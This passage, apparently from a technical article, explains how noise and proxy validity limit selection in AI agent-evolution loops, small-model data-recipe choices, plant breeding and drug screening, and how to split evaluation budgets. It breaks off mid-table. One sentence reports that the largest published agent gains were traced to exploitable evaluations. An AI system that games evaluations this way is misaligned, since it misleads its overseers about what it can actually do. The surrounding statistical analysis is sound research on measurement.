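Averaging several answers to each question can reduce the error further. Wang calculated the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The last column shows the smallest difference that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

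| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps this much because, when two models answer the same questions, the noise from sampling answers is usually larger than the noise from choosing questions. Wang found an especially large difference between two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, where the standard error from choosing questions on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the standard error from sampling answers. Candidates in a selection loop are often as closely related as those two runs.

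If the budget allows a fixed number of answers, though, it is better to spend them on new questions than on repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an average score over n questions with T answers each as

σ_b² ÷ n + σ_w² ÷ (n × T)

where σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² the variance between answers to one question. A new question reduces both terms, but a repeat reduces only the second. In their example, 100 questions with four answers each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 answers each. Repeats become useful once the questions run out.

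Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting an intraclass correlation, a ratio with the same form as h². They calculate it between questions for a single agent, so a high value means some questions are consistently harder than others, which doesn't show whether the test can distinguish two candidates.

### Noise from training seeds

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that had compared fine-tuning recipes without checking whether running the same recipe twice gave the same result. They then changed only the seed, which set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. Scores varied by roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error they expected from a 1,000-question test. They attribute the variation to training because the model always chose its most likely next token.

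Training two versions of a model from the same seed can cancel some of this noise, much as testing them on the same questions does. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a first stage of training on artificial data improves language models with 3 billion parameters. Across three seeds, the ordinary model's average score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, while the gain from the extra stage, measured within each seed, ranged only from 1.7 to 1.9 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the within-seed effect still ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so an experiment with one seed could have found either a loss or a gain. Sharing a seed is likely to help less when an edit changes the model's size or data, because the two versions have less in common.

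Fixing one source of randomness in training may not reduce the noise much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives the standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, for small models trained five times each. It was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. Standard deviations from five runs are rough, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters also varied greatly between seeds on most benchmarks, even when the data order was fixed.

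In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to measure noise that takes less compute than retraining. They trained billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. When scores on a benchmark varied a lot across these models, a single model's score on it also fluctuated a lot near the end of training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the score varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A single training run can therefore show which benchmarks are noisiest, but measuring the exact size of the seed noise still requires retraining.

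### How many runs a comparison needs

Zeng and colleagues measured both kinds of variance in agent evolution, where a loop improves an agent by rewriting its prompts, skills (written instructions for particular kinds of task), memories or surrounding code. They carried out 1,030 independent runs of seven methods, with six language models and four benchmarks, and scored each run's final product 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks.

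The evaluation noise was estimated from repeated scores of the same product. The run-to-run variance, τ², was estimated from the differences between the products' average scores, after subtracting the noise that remained in those averages. τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and benchmark. The estimate of τ² was negative for 9 of the 117 combinations, so noise alone could explain the differences between runs in those cases.

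The variance that matters depends on what is being compared. When comparing finished prompts, only evaluation noise matters, and repeated scoring can reduce it. A comparison of the methods that produced the prompts must also account for run-to-run variance, because the next person to use a method will get a different prompt.

Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution to see how large an improvement researchers are trying to detect. The median lead of a proposed method over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points, and half of the leads were between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run. Leads over unoptimized agents were sometimes far larger, but Zeng and colleagues traced most of the largest gains to exploitable evaluations.

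The number of runs needed follows from the standard error of the difference. With N runs per method, each scored once, the difference between two methods' averages has a variance of 2(τ² + σ_e²) ÷ N. A test at the 5% level requires a measured difference of 1.96 standard errors. To pass it 80% of the time, the true difference, Δ, has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for N gives

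N = 2 × (2.80 ÷ Δ)² × (τ² + σ_e²)

On Terminal-Bench, the score from a single run scored once typically has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so τ² + σ_e² is 16.8. Detecting a lead of 3.4 points would take N = 2 × (2.80 ÷ 3.4)² × 16.8 = 22.8, or 23 runs per method. One evolution run uses about 43 million tokens, so comparing two methods would take about 2 billion tokens before any final scoring. Detecting a lead of 1.2 points would take 181 runs per method.

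| Benchmark | Standard deviation of one run, scored once | Runs per method to detect 3.4 points | The same, with many scores per run | How often one run per method identifies the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 1.7 points | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 2.6 points | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 3.7 points | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 4.1 points | 23 | 3 | 33% |

The fourth column shows how much repeated scoring can reduce the number of runs required. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all the variance is evaluation noise, so scoring each product many times cuts the number from 23 to 3. On ALFWorld, where agents carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, repeated scoring only halves the number, because the runs produce prompts of varying quality.

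The last column also depends on how far apart the methods' average scores are. With one of the models on ALFWorld, the four averages ranged from 43% to 61%, so comparing one run per method often identified the best one despite the noise. On Terminal-Bench, this comparison identified the best method only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

Bjarnason and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for finished agents on SWE-bench Verified, where the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

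### Choosing from a fixed pool of candidates

Noise makes whole methods hard to compare and also affects each choice within a run. Zeng and colleagues studied these choices with two fixed pools of 100 written skills for agents working on Terminal-Bench.

They used the first pool to test whether a language model proposes any skills worth selecting. Agents attempted ten new tasks 16 times with each skill. The average success rate was 49.2%, and the estimated rate with the best skill for each task was 61.8%. Much of that difference is luck, because the same method gave 58.4% on simulated pools of equally good skills. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills really were better for particular tasks. This excess depends on how much the statistical model assumes skills can differ. Other settings gave 2.2 to 6.4 points, and the lowest figure was within the margin of error.

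The evidence that any one skill was better across all ten tasks is weaker. The top skill averaged 57.5%, 8.3 points above the mean. But each average came from 160 attempts, so its noise could have a standard deviation of up to 4 points. The best of 100 equally good skills could then appear as much as 10 points above the mean, so luck may explain most or all of the top skill's lead.

The second pool was used to test whether common ways of choosing could find the better skills. For each of 11 tasks, the selector was given the result of one attempt with each skill, and further attempts provided an estimate of the skill's quality. The higher scorer of two skills was the better one 49.7% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. The rank correlation between the attempt's result and the skill's estimated quality was 0.054. The selection rules of two published methods used two attempts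 per skill and were right 48.6% of the time.

A language model acting as a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did no better. It read the full record of an attempt without knowing whether the attempt had succeeded, then rated the skill or compared two skills. It was right 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the instructions. A stronger judge might do better. No selector that considered all 100 skills found one as good as perfect selection would find among five.

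These figures are for a test of only one attempt at one task. Each result was a pass or a fail, so many comparisons were ties, which the analysis broke at random. Loops usually add up results over many tasks, which gives them more information. In a separate experiment on Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues had an evolution method score each candidate 16 times instead of once. The average final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, which suggests that noise had limited the method's gains.

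Both pools came from Terminal-Bench, so the proportion of good skills and the difficulty of finding them may differ elsewhere. All the models had frozen weights, so the results may not apply to methods that train the model. Zeng and colleagues also leave open whether noise limits searches for programs that a computer can score exactly, such as faster code for graphics chips, where published gains have accumulated more steadily.

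## Checking how well a cheap test predicts the real goal

A loop can score its candidates precisely and still keep the wrong one, because the candidate that scores best on the test may not be the best at the real goal. Developers can't afford to train a large language model for every idea, so they usually compare ideas on small models. Plant breeders face the same problem when they judge new varieties on research stations instead of farms, as do drug companies when they test compounds on cells and animals before people. How well such a test works depends on the proxy correlation, which is the correlation between candidates' test scores and their performance on the real goal.

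### Selecting on one trait to improve another

Breeders call the improvement in one trait that comes from selecting on another a *correlated response*. Selecting on test scores raises true performance on the test by i × h × σ_test, where h is the square root of the test's heritability. Each point of true test performance is worth, on average, the proxy correlation × σ_goal ÷ σ_test points on the goal, which is the slope of a regression line. Multiplying the two cancels σ_test:

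gain on the goal = i × h of the test × proxy correlation × σ of the goal

This makes the same assumptions as the earlier formula, i × r × σ, but the accuracy r is now h times the proxy correlation.

A test's *reliability* is how consistently it scores the same candidate. Averaging repeated runs improves reliability and so raises h. Its *validity* is how well true performance on the test predicts true performance on the goal, which averaging doesn't improve. The next table shows the gain from picking the best of 100 candidates whose true values on the goal have a standard deviation of 1 point. As in the running example, the noise in a single run is three times the spread in true performance on the test.

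| Runs averaged per candidate | Test measures the goal directly | Proxy correlation of 0.6 | Proxy correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 points | 0.48 points | 0.24 points |
| 10 | 1.82 points | 1.09 points | 0.55 points |
| 100 | 2.40 points | 1.44 points | 0.72 points |
| Unlimited (no noise) | 2.51 points | 1.50 points | 0.75 points |

Selecting with a noise-free proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.3 gains 0.75 points, about the same as selecting with one noisy score on the goal itself. If the correlation is 0.6, the gain is 1.5 points, nearly twice the gain from the noisy score.

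Noise also makes the proxy correlation hard to measure. The observed correlation between test scores and goal scores is the proxy correlation multiplied by the h (square root of heritability) of the test and of the goal, so breeders divide by both h values to recover the proxy correlation. *Target Population of Environments for Wheat Breeding in India* does this to compare selection sites with the environments where farmers will grow the wheat. If the proxy correlation is 0.6, and the heritability is 0.5 for the test and 0.1 for the goal, the observed correlation would be only 0.13. With 50 candidates scored on both, the estimated proxy correlation would have a standard error of about 0.6, too large to distinguish a good proxy from a useless one.

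A very good proxy can therefore show a low observed correlation. Fischer, Fukai and colleagues (2012), in *Field Phenotyping Strategies and Breeding for Adaptation of Rice to Drought*, advise rice breeders to treat two trial sites as the same kind of environment if variety averages at the two consistently correlate at 0.3 or more. A trial with three or four plots per variety usually has a heritability of only 0.3 to 0.4, so if noise were the only difference between two sites, their results would correlate at about 0.3 to 0.4.

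### When indirect selection beats direct selection

Breeders compare the two approaches with a ratio from Falconer and Mackay's genetics textbook, which *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain* applies to a forage grass:

indirect gain ÷ direct gain = (i_test × h_test × proxy correlation) ÷ (i_goal × h_goal)

Indirect selection produces a larger gain than direct selection when the ratio is above 1. With equal numbers of candidates, the proxy's correlation with the goal must exceed h_goal ÷ h_test. In the running example, a noise-free proxy needs a correlation above 0.32. If using the proxy also makes it possible to test 1,000 candidates instead of 100, a correlation of 0.24 is enough. Breeders who want to maximize gain per year also adjust for cycle time, so a proxy that halves the length of a round needs only half the correlation.

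Some traits meet this condition. *Nitrogen use efficiency in bread wheat* compares two ways to select for performance with less fertilizer: testing under full fertilization and testing under reduced fertilization. For one trait, selecting under full fertilization had a predicted advantage of 18%, mainly because heritability was much lower in the poorly fertilized plots. However, the estimated genetic correlation was 1.05. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so this shows how imprecise noise-corrected estimates can be. Capping the correlation at 1 would reduce the advantage to about 12%. In *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs*, the predicted response in a tail-damage score was 0.61 genetic standard deviations when selecting on a different damage score, compared with 0.54 when selecting on the tail-damage score itself.

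In other cases the correlation is too low to rely on the cheap test. *Phenotypic and genome-wide association analyses for nitrogen use efficiency related traits* reports that maize yields under high and low nitrogen correlated at nearly 0.70 in one set of trials but below 0.50 in another. It recommends testing plants in the conditions where farmers will grow them.

### Trial sites and farmers' fields

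Rice breeders have often used well-watered research stations to select varieties for drought-prone farms. They screened early for height, maturity and grain quality, and tested only the few remaining varieties under the stress of farmers' fields. Fischer and colleagues report that this often produced varieties that did well when water was plentiful and poorly in a drought. They describe a "chain of correlation" between the screening site and the farm, and tell breeders to test it before adopting a screening method.

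Yield without drought may predict yield under drought better than that experience suggests. Fischer and colleagues cite a genetic correlation of 0.8 between the two. Some of the trouble probably came from selecting on other traits first. Leaf rolling, for example, is reliable but not valid. Its heritability is about 0.8, so breeders can score it consistently, but it has little or no association with yield. Fischer and colleagues still consider it useful for confirming that the plants in an experiment are short of water.

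Crop varieties can rank differently on farms than in trial plots, even when the plots are realistic. *Developing high-quality value-added cereals for organic systems in the US Upper Midwest* found that wheat lines ranked differently by yield at research stations and on farms in the same year, though some of that difference may be noise. In German wheat trials, results for grain quality matched farm results more closely. *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield and quality* found a correlation of 0.93 between official trials and farms for sedimentation value, a measure of protein quality that depends mostly on the variety.

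The harm from a poor proxy often becomes visible only after release. In *In pursuit of a better world*, Kholová, Urban and colleagues (2021) reviewed crop breeding at CGIAR, a network of public research centers for developing countries. They report that many of its varieties were never adopted by farmers, often because the breeding targets didn't reflect what users needed. In Nigeria, cassava that farmers had selected themselves, and that no program had released, covered more than half of the area under modern varieties. Large private seed companies, by contrast, may test on thousands of farms each season.

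### Drug discovery

Drug companies screen far more candidates than breeders do, and a much smaller share of them are good. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, tried to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory methods became vastly more efficient. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year, for example, grew perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s.

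In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate has a result on a laboratory test and a true value in patients, and the two follow a joint bell curve. The correlation between them is the test's *predictive validity*. Scannell and Bosley define it for very large samples to separate it from reliability, which makes it the same idea as the proxy correlation. A candidate is good if its value in patients exceeds a high bar, and the company advances every candidate whose test result exceeds a threshold. Screening more candidates allows a stricter threshold. The outcome is the share of advanced candidates that are good.

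The next table applies the model to one of the cases they examined, in which one candidate in 100,000 is good.

| Predictive validity | Advancing the top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 | Top 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06% are good | 0.11% | 0.18% |
| 0.4 | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.65% |
| 0.5 | 0.45% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 5.4% |

Starting from the first column, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as screening ten times as many candidates, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 helps as much as screening a hundred times as many. Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they studied, a change of 0.1 in the correlation mattered more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates screened. They suspect that most drug researchers would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise.

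Validity matters so much here because ordinary candidates far outnumber good ones. Every test has quirks, and in a huge pool many ordinary candidates will suit those quirks well enough to outscore a good one. Mistakes are less frequent when good candidates are common, so a better test helps less. If one candidate in ten is good and the company advances the top 1%, improving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the share of good candidates among those advanced from 52% to 65%, whereas the same improvement more than doubles that share in the table.

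The model counts successes above a threshold, which suits a search for rare breakthroughs. A loop that accumulates small improvements depends instead on the average gain, which is proportional to the correlation between the test and the real goal. Raising that correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore increases the average gain by 20%. Getting the same increase just by testing more candidates would take about 460 of them instead of 100, so validity is still valuable here, but less so than in a search for breakthroughs.

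Using several mediocre tests is less efficient than using one good one. Scannell and Bosley simulated a case in which a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With one test that had a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, it took 14 candidates to find each good one. With three tests in a row, which had correlations of 0.6 with the goal and with each other, it took 70. Adding a second test can reduce the share of good candidates among those that pass if it correlates strongly with the first test and weakly with the goal.

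A 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, gives an example from the search for antibacterial drugs. Screens of a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 were more productive than screens of about ten million compounds against chosen molecular targets around 2000. The paper also estimates that raising the combined validity of all the work before human trials from a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per drug entering trials. Telling those two correlations apart with confidence would take sample sizes in the hundreds.

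Scannell and Bosley argue that costs rose because the best disease models led to good drugs and were no longer needed, so research moved on to diseases with worse models. The calculation shows that a gradual fall in validity could have canceled enormous gains in speed. It is much harder to establish whether this happened, because companies rarely know how valid their tests are.

The benefit of better validity also depends on how strict the selection is. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, distinguish a trial's observed result, its noise-free result, and the drug's real worth. In their example, raising validity from a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 made a successful trial 18% more likely to have found a profitable drug. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 made this only 1.5% more likely. But 39% of drugs passed this trial, and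 at a correlation of 0.8 they already included nearly all the profitable ones. An AI system that keeps one candidate in a thousand would still benefit from the second improvement.

### Small training runs as predictors of large ones

AI developers rely on a similar chain of correlations when they choose training data. They train small models on several *data recipes* (sources of text, or ways of filtering and mixing it), then train the large model on the recipe that produces the best small model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice by training 1,050 models, using 25 recipes, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. In about 80% of pairs, the recipe that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion.

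For scores that follow a joint bell curve, the share of pairs ranked correctly gives the accuracy r directly:

share of pairs correct = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

An r of 0.32 gives the 60% in the running example, and a share of 80% corresponds to an r of about 0.81. At that higher r, choosing a recipe with small models would achieve roughly 81% of the gain from comparing all the recipes at full size. This r reflects both the noise in the small runs and any real change in the ranking between small and full size.

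A developer can also train models of several sizes on each recipe, fit a curve and extrapolate to the large model. Unlike a ranking at a single size, this can in principle predict a crossover, where one recipe is worse at small sizes but better at large ones. Yet Magnusson and colleagues tried eight curve-fitting methods, and none made better decisions than single-size ranking for the same compute. The fitted trends often crossed, but the researchers had difficulty separating real crossovers from noise.

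Some benchmarks predict much better than others. For each benchmark, Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores among small models by the noise between checkpoints late in training. Across benchmarks, this signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked pairs of recipes correctly. Neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted this accuracy well, as expected if prediction depends on the small runs' heritability.

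Changing how a benchmark is scored can greatly improve predictions from small models. A small model may solve almost no programming problems, which makes its accuracy a poor measure of its training data, but the probabilities it assigns to correct solutions may still vary with that data. When Magnusson and colleagues used those probabilities to predict large models' accuracy on two programming benchmarks, the share of correct decisions about training data rose from near chance to about 80%. This advantage disappeared as the small runs approached the target's size, and accuracy became the better predictor on many benchmarks. That fits the breeders' condition that a proxy is better only while the direct measure is too unreliable.

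Heineman and colleagues found an even larger improvement on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the share of correct decisions rose from 51% to 90%. But they used the same metric for small and large models, so the 90% is for predicting the large models' probabilities, not how many problems they solve. Magnusson and colleagues kept accuracy as the goal, and their predictions for two mathematics benchmarks stayed near chance. Part of Heineman and colleagues' improvement therefore comes from choosing an easier goal to predict.

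Other ways of reducing noise had smaller effects. Averaging the scores of a model's last few checkpoints raised the share of correct decisions from 68.9% to 71.3% on an average of 30 benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using only the 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios added 2.6 points. Other researchers had found mislabeled questions in many of the noisiest subjects, so dropping those subjects may also improve validity. Dropping a noisy subject whose questions are sound could reduce validity.

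### When the small run differs in the wrong way

Some failures come from how developers set up the small runs, and repeating the runs would not fix them. Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings to make the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, point out that developers later tune the large model's settings to its data. They compared the web dataset DCLM with a version that had more duplicates removed. DCLM was better at one common learning rate, but the other version was better at a slightly higher one.

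They then compared 23 recipes on small models and on larger ones that they had tuned separately for each recipe. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the two was below 0.75. With much lower ones it rose above 0.92. For one training step with learning rate η, the change in a model's error is approximately

−η × (alignment of the training data with the test data) + η² × (a curvature term)

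When the learning rate η is tiny, the first part dominates, and it ranks datasets similarly in small and large models. At ordinary rates, the curvature term can reverse the order. Wang and colleagues recommend training small language models at rates of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, which are 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The small models perform worse at these rates, but they better predict how datasets will rank in large models. The largest models in the study had a billion parameters, and every run used each piece of data once, so these rates may not work as well for predicting results in much larger models or with repeated data.

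Small experiments can also mispredict large training runs because they repeat data less. High-quality text is scarce, so a long run has to reuse it more often than a short one does. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) shows that this difference makes small experiments favor the wrong mixture of scarce and plentiful text. Repeating the scarce text as many times in the small run as in the large one was enough to restore accurate predictions.

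The best number of repetitions can depend on model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia-derived dataset than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions did better by 0.139 nats, a unit of prediction error. Measuring the smaller models more precisely would not have revealed this reversal, because the ranking really differed between the two sizes.

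Under favorable conditions, rankings from small models can hold for much larger ones. RegMix, a popular method for choosing data mixtures, assumes that the order of mixtures stays largely the same as models grow. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls this rank invariance. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) tested it by training models with about a million parameters on 512 mixtures. Statistical models fitted to those results predicted the ranking of 64 mixtures for billion-parameter models with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. Fitting one statistical model to all 512 runs probably averages out much of their noise. Results like these support using small experiments to choose mixtures of that kind, but not to make every training decision.

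### Why a proxy can be weaker among the best candidates

A correlation measured over a whole pool of candidates depends partly on easy comparisons, because almost any test can separate a terrible candidate from an excellent one. The true differences among the top candidates are smaller, but the test's errors are just as large.

With a joint bell curve, the size of the drop depends only on how much selection narrows the spread of test results. If u is the standard deviation among the selected candidates divided by that in the whole pool, then

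correlation among the selected = ρu ÷ √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

where ρ is the correlation in the whole pool. The top 5% on a noise-free test have about 37% of the original spread. A proxy correlation of 0.8 over all candidates then falls to 0.44 among them, and one of 0.6 falls to 0.27. The regression line is the same in both groups, so the formula for the gain from the whole pool still holds. But a test that is good at discarding weak candidates may be poor at choosing among the finalists, and a later round that starts from the finalists has both a lower proxy correlation and less true spread to exploit.

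The same effect can make a good test look bad. In drug discovery, only candidates that passed the earlier tests reach patients, so companies never learn how the rejected ones would have done. Scannell and colleagues note that this makes it nearly impossible to measure a test's validity on a representative set. A correlation calculated only from drugs that reached trials will usually understate how useful the earlier tests were.

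The relationship can also weaken in ways that a bell curve doesn't capture, for example when the best candidates reach the test's maximum score or score well by exploiting the test. A developer can check for this by scoring some candidates from the whole pool, and some of the finalists, on both the cheap test and the real goal. The 25 recipes in *DataDecide* range from lightly filtered web text to heavily selected educational pages, so the 80% agreement on them may overstate the agreement in a loop that compares minor variants of one good recipe. The two versions of DCLM were such variants, and a slight change in learning rate reversed their order.

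## Dividing a fixed budget between more candidates and better measurement

Even with a good test, a loop with a fixed evaluation budget can either score many candidates once each or score fewer candidates several times. Scoring more candidates raises the selection intensity, while scoring each candidate more times raises the accuracy.

### The best split for one round

Suppose each candidate gets n independent scores and the loop ranks candidates by their averages, which have a heritability of

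h² = σ² ÷ (σ² + σ_e² ÷ n)

A budget of B evaluations covers N = B ÷ n candidates. Picking the one with the best average then gains

gain = i(N) × σ² ÷ √(σ² + σ_e² ÷ n)

where i(N) is the selection intensity for the best of N. The next table applies this to the running example with 100 evaluations.

| Candidates | Scores per candidate | Heritability | Accuracy | Intensity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
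| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 2.51 | 0.79 points |
| 50 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 0.96 points |
| 20 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.87 | 1.12 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.54 | 1.12 points |
| 5 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 0.97 points |
| 2 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.52 points |

The best split is 14 candidates with seven scores each, which gains 1.13 points. Scoring 1,000 candidates once each gains 1.03 points and takes about ten times as many scores. A weak proxy lowers every gain in the table by the same factor, so it doesn't change the best split.

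Any number of candidates from 8 to 25 gives at least 95% of the maximum gain. Going from 10 candidates to 20, for example, raises the intensity by 21% and lowers the accuracy by 18%, and these changes cancel. This flexibility helps because the best split depends on the true spread σ, which is hard to estimate. The losses are large only at the extremes. When scores are almost pure noise, doubling the number of scores per candidate raises accuracy by nearly 41%, but at a heritability of one half, it raises accuracy by only about 15%.

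Simulations of breeding programs have found similar optima. In a livestock simulation with 14,000 offspring available for testing, *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs* found it best to test 112 candidate parents, with 125 offspring each. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* compared increasing population size with increasing replication in simulated plant breeding. A formula gave the same best split as the simulations in 9 of 12 cases, and in the other three the difference between splits was often negligible.

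Field data support the heritability formula only roughly. *Phenotyping replication strongly influences genomic predictive ability in sweet sorghum* reports that going from one plot per variety to four raised the heritability of grain yield from 0.20 to 0.54 in one environment, from 0.36 to 0.58 in a second and from 0.19 to 0.67 in a third. From the single-plot figures, the formula predicts 0.50, 0.70 and 0.48 with four plots. Errors in the single-plot estimates could account for much of the discrepancy.

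### How noise, budget and cost change the split

When tests are noisier, the best split has fewer candidates and more scores per candidate. In the next table, the true spread is fixed at 1 point and the budget at 100 evaluations.

| Noise standard deviation | Best split | Gain | Gain from scoring 100 candidates once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 100 candidates, 1 score each | 2.24 points | 2.24 points |
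| 1 point | 50 candidates, 2 scores each | 1.84 points | 1.77 points |
| 3 points | 14 candidates, 7 scores each | 1.13 points | 0.79 points |
| 10 points | 5 candidates, 20 scores each | 0.47 points | 0.25 points |

Even when noise is overwhelming, testing fewer than five candidates doesn't help, because the gain is then proportional to i(N) ÷ √N, which peaks at N = 5.

A larger budget should buy more of both. With 1,000 evaluations in the running example, 50 candidates with 20 scores each gain 1.87 points.

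So far only evaluations have counted against the budget, but a language model has to write each candidate, and some candidates need hours of training before they can be scored. Suppose making a candidate uses as much of the budget as ten evaluations, and the total budget is still equivalent to 100 evaluations. The best plan is then to make five candidates and score each one ten times, which gains 0.84 points. Scoring each candidate only once would allow nine candidates but gain 0.47 points.

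Crop researchers often use a simpler rule. According to *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials*, a trial has enough replicates when its heritability reaches 0.75, which requires 3 × σ_e² ÷ σ² replicates. In the running example that is 27 scores per candidate, so 100 evaluations would cover only three candidates and gain 0.73 points. The rule suits a committee judging a fixed list of varieties. A loop that can choose the number of candidates should usually accept a lower heritability, about 0.44 at the optimum in this example.

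The kind of repeated measurement also matters. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* reports that studies of this problem consistently recommended more locations or years, with a single plot per variety at each. The same reasoning favors using answers on new questions before repeating old ones. Extra plots become worthwhile if a breeding program can't add locations.

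### An early answer from genetic algorithms

Computer scientists studied this trade-off in the 1990s. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, used order statistics to predict how noise slows a genetic algorithm that picks parents by small tournaments. In 1996 they derived the best number of evaluations to average for each candidate. Yu, Goldberg and Sastry (2003), in *Optimal Sampling and Speed-Up for Genetic Algorithms on the Sampled OneMax Problem*, give the result as

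n = √((α ÷ β) × (σ_e² ÷ σ²))

where α is the fixed cost of handling a candidate and β is the cost of one evaluation. Miller (1997), in *Noise, Sampling, and Efficient Genetic Algorithms*, developed methods for finding the best sample size within a fixed computing time.

If producing a candidate in the running example uses as much of the budget as ten evaluations, this formula gives √(10 × 9) = 9.5 scores per candidate, close to the ten calculated above. If producing candidates uses none of the budget, the formula gives the minimum of one score each, whereas the one-round calculation gives seven. This is probably because a genetic algorithm recombines many parents. A useful fragment appears in many candidates at once, so a large population averages out the noise in their scores. A loop that copies a single winner lacks this averaging, so it has to measure that winner well.

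Yu and colleagues found that partial evaluation often gives no overall speed-up. Their test problem was to maximize the number of ones in a string of 100 bits, using an evaluator that checked only some of the positions. Noisier scores required a larger population. Under one standard rule for population size, complete evaluation was clearly best, and under another, the choice between partial and complete evaluation made a difference of about 1%. Partial evaluation was faster only when the population was already larger than necessary.

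Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* that averaging too many scores can also be harmful. For a simple algorithm that keeps one solution and tries one change at a time, scoring each solution more times can cut the running time from exponential to polynomial, but scoring it even more times can make the running time exponential again. They also constructed a problem on which varying the number of scores works, but neither a fixed number of scores nor a larger population does.

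### Testing in stages

Giving every candidate the same number of scores is wasteful, because after one or two scores some candidates are already unlikely to be the best. Breeders therefore test in stages. In *Models to estimate genetic gain of soybean seed yield*, a simulated breeding program starts each new line in a single plot at one location. Of every 10,000 lines, the best 1,000 go on to two locations, then 200 to three, 40 to eight and 8 to twelve. Counting each line at each location as one test, this takes about 13,000 tests, compared with 260,000 if every line went through every stage.

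Real breeding programs also select in stages. *The effect of selection on allele frequencies and diversity in wheat* describes a four-stage program in which 1.9% of the starting lines reached the last stage. Average yield rose by 144 kg per hectare with each stage of selection. Breeders can plan such programs with a computer search. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* does this by calculating the expected gain for every possible allocation of lines and locations to stages under a given budget.

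In machine learning, the same problem is called *best-arm identification*. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler has a limited number of pulls and wants to find the machine with the highest average payout. *Successive halving*, which Karnin and colleagues proposed in 2013, is a simple solution. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) extended it to choosing the settings of training runs. It works as follows:

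1. Divide the budget equally among log₂ N rounds, where N is the number of candidates.
2. In each round, divide that round's share equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Rank them and discard the worse half.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

With 16 candidates and 100 evaluations, each of the four rounds can use up to 25 evaluations. All 16 candidates get one score each, the best eight get three more each, the best four get six more each, and the last two get twelve more each. This uses only 88 evaluations, because 25 doesn't divide evenly among the candidates in any round, and each finalist ends up with 22 scores. The next table compares approximate gains in the running example, assuming the loop ranks candidates at each stage by the average of all their scores so far.

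| Plan | Evaluations | Gain |
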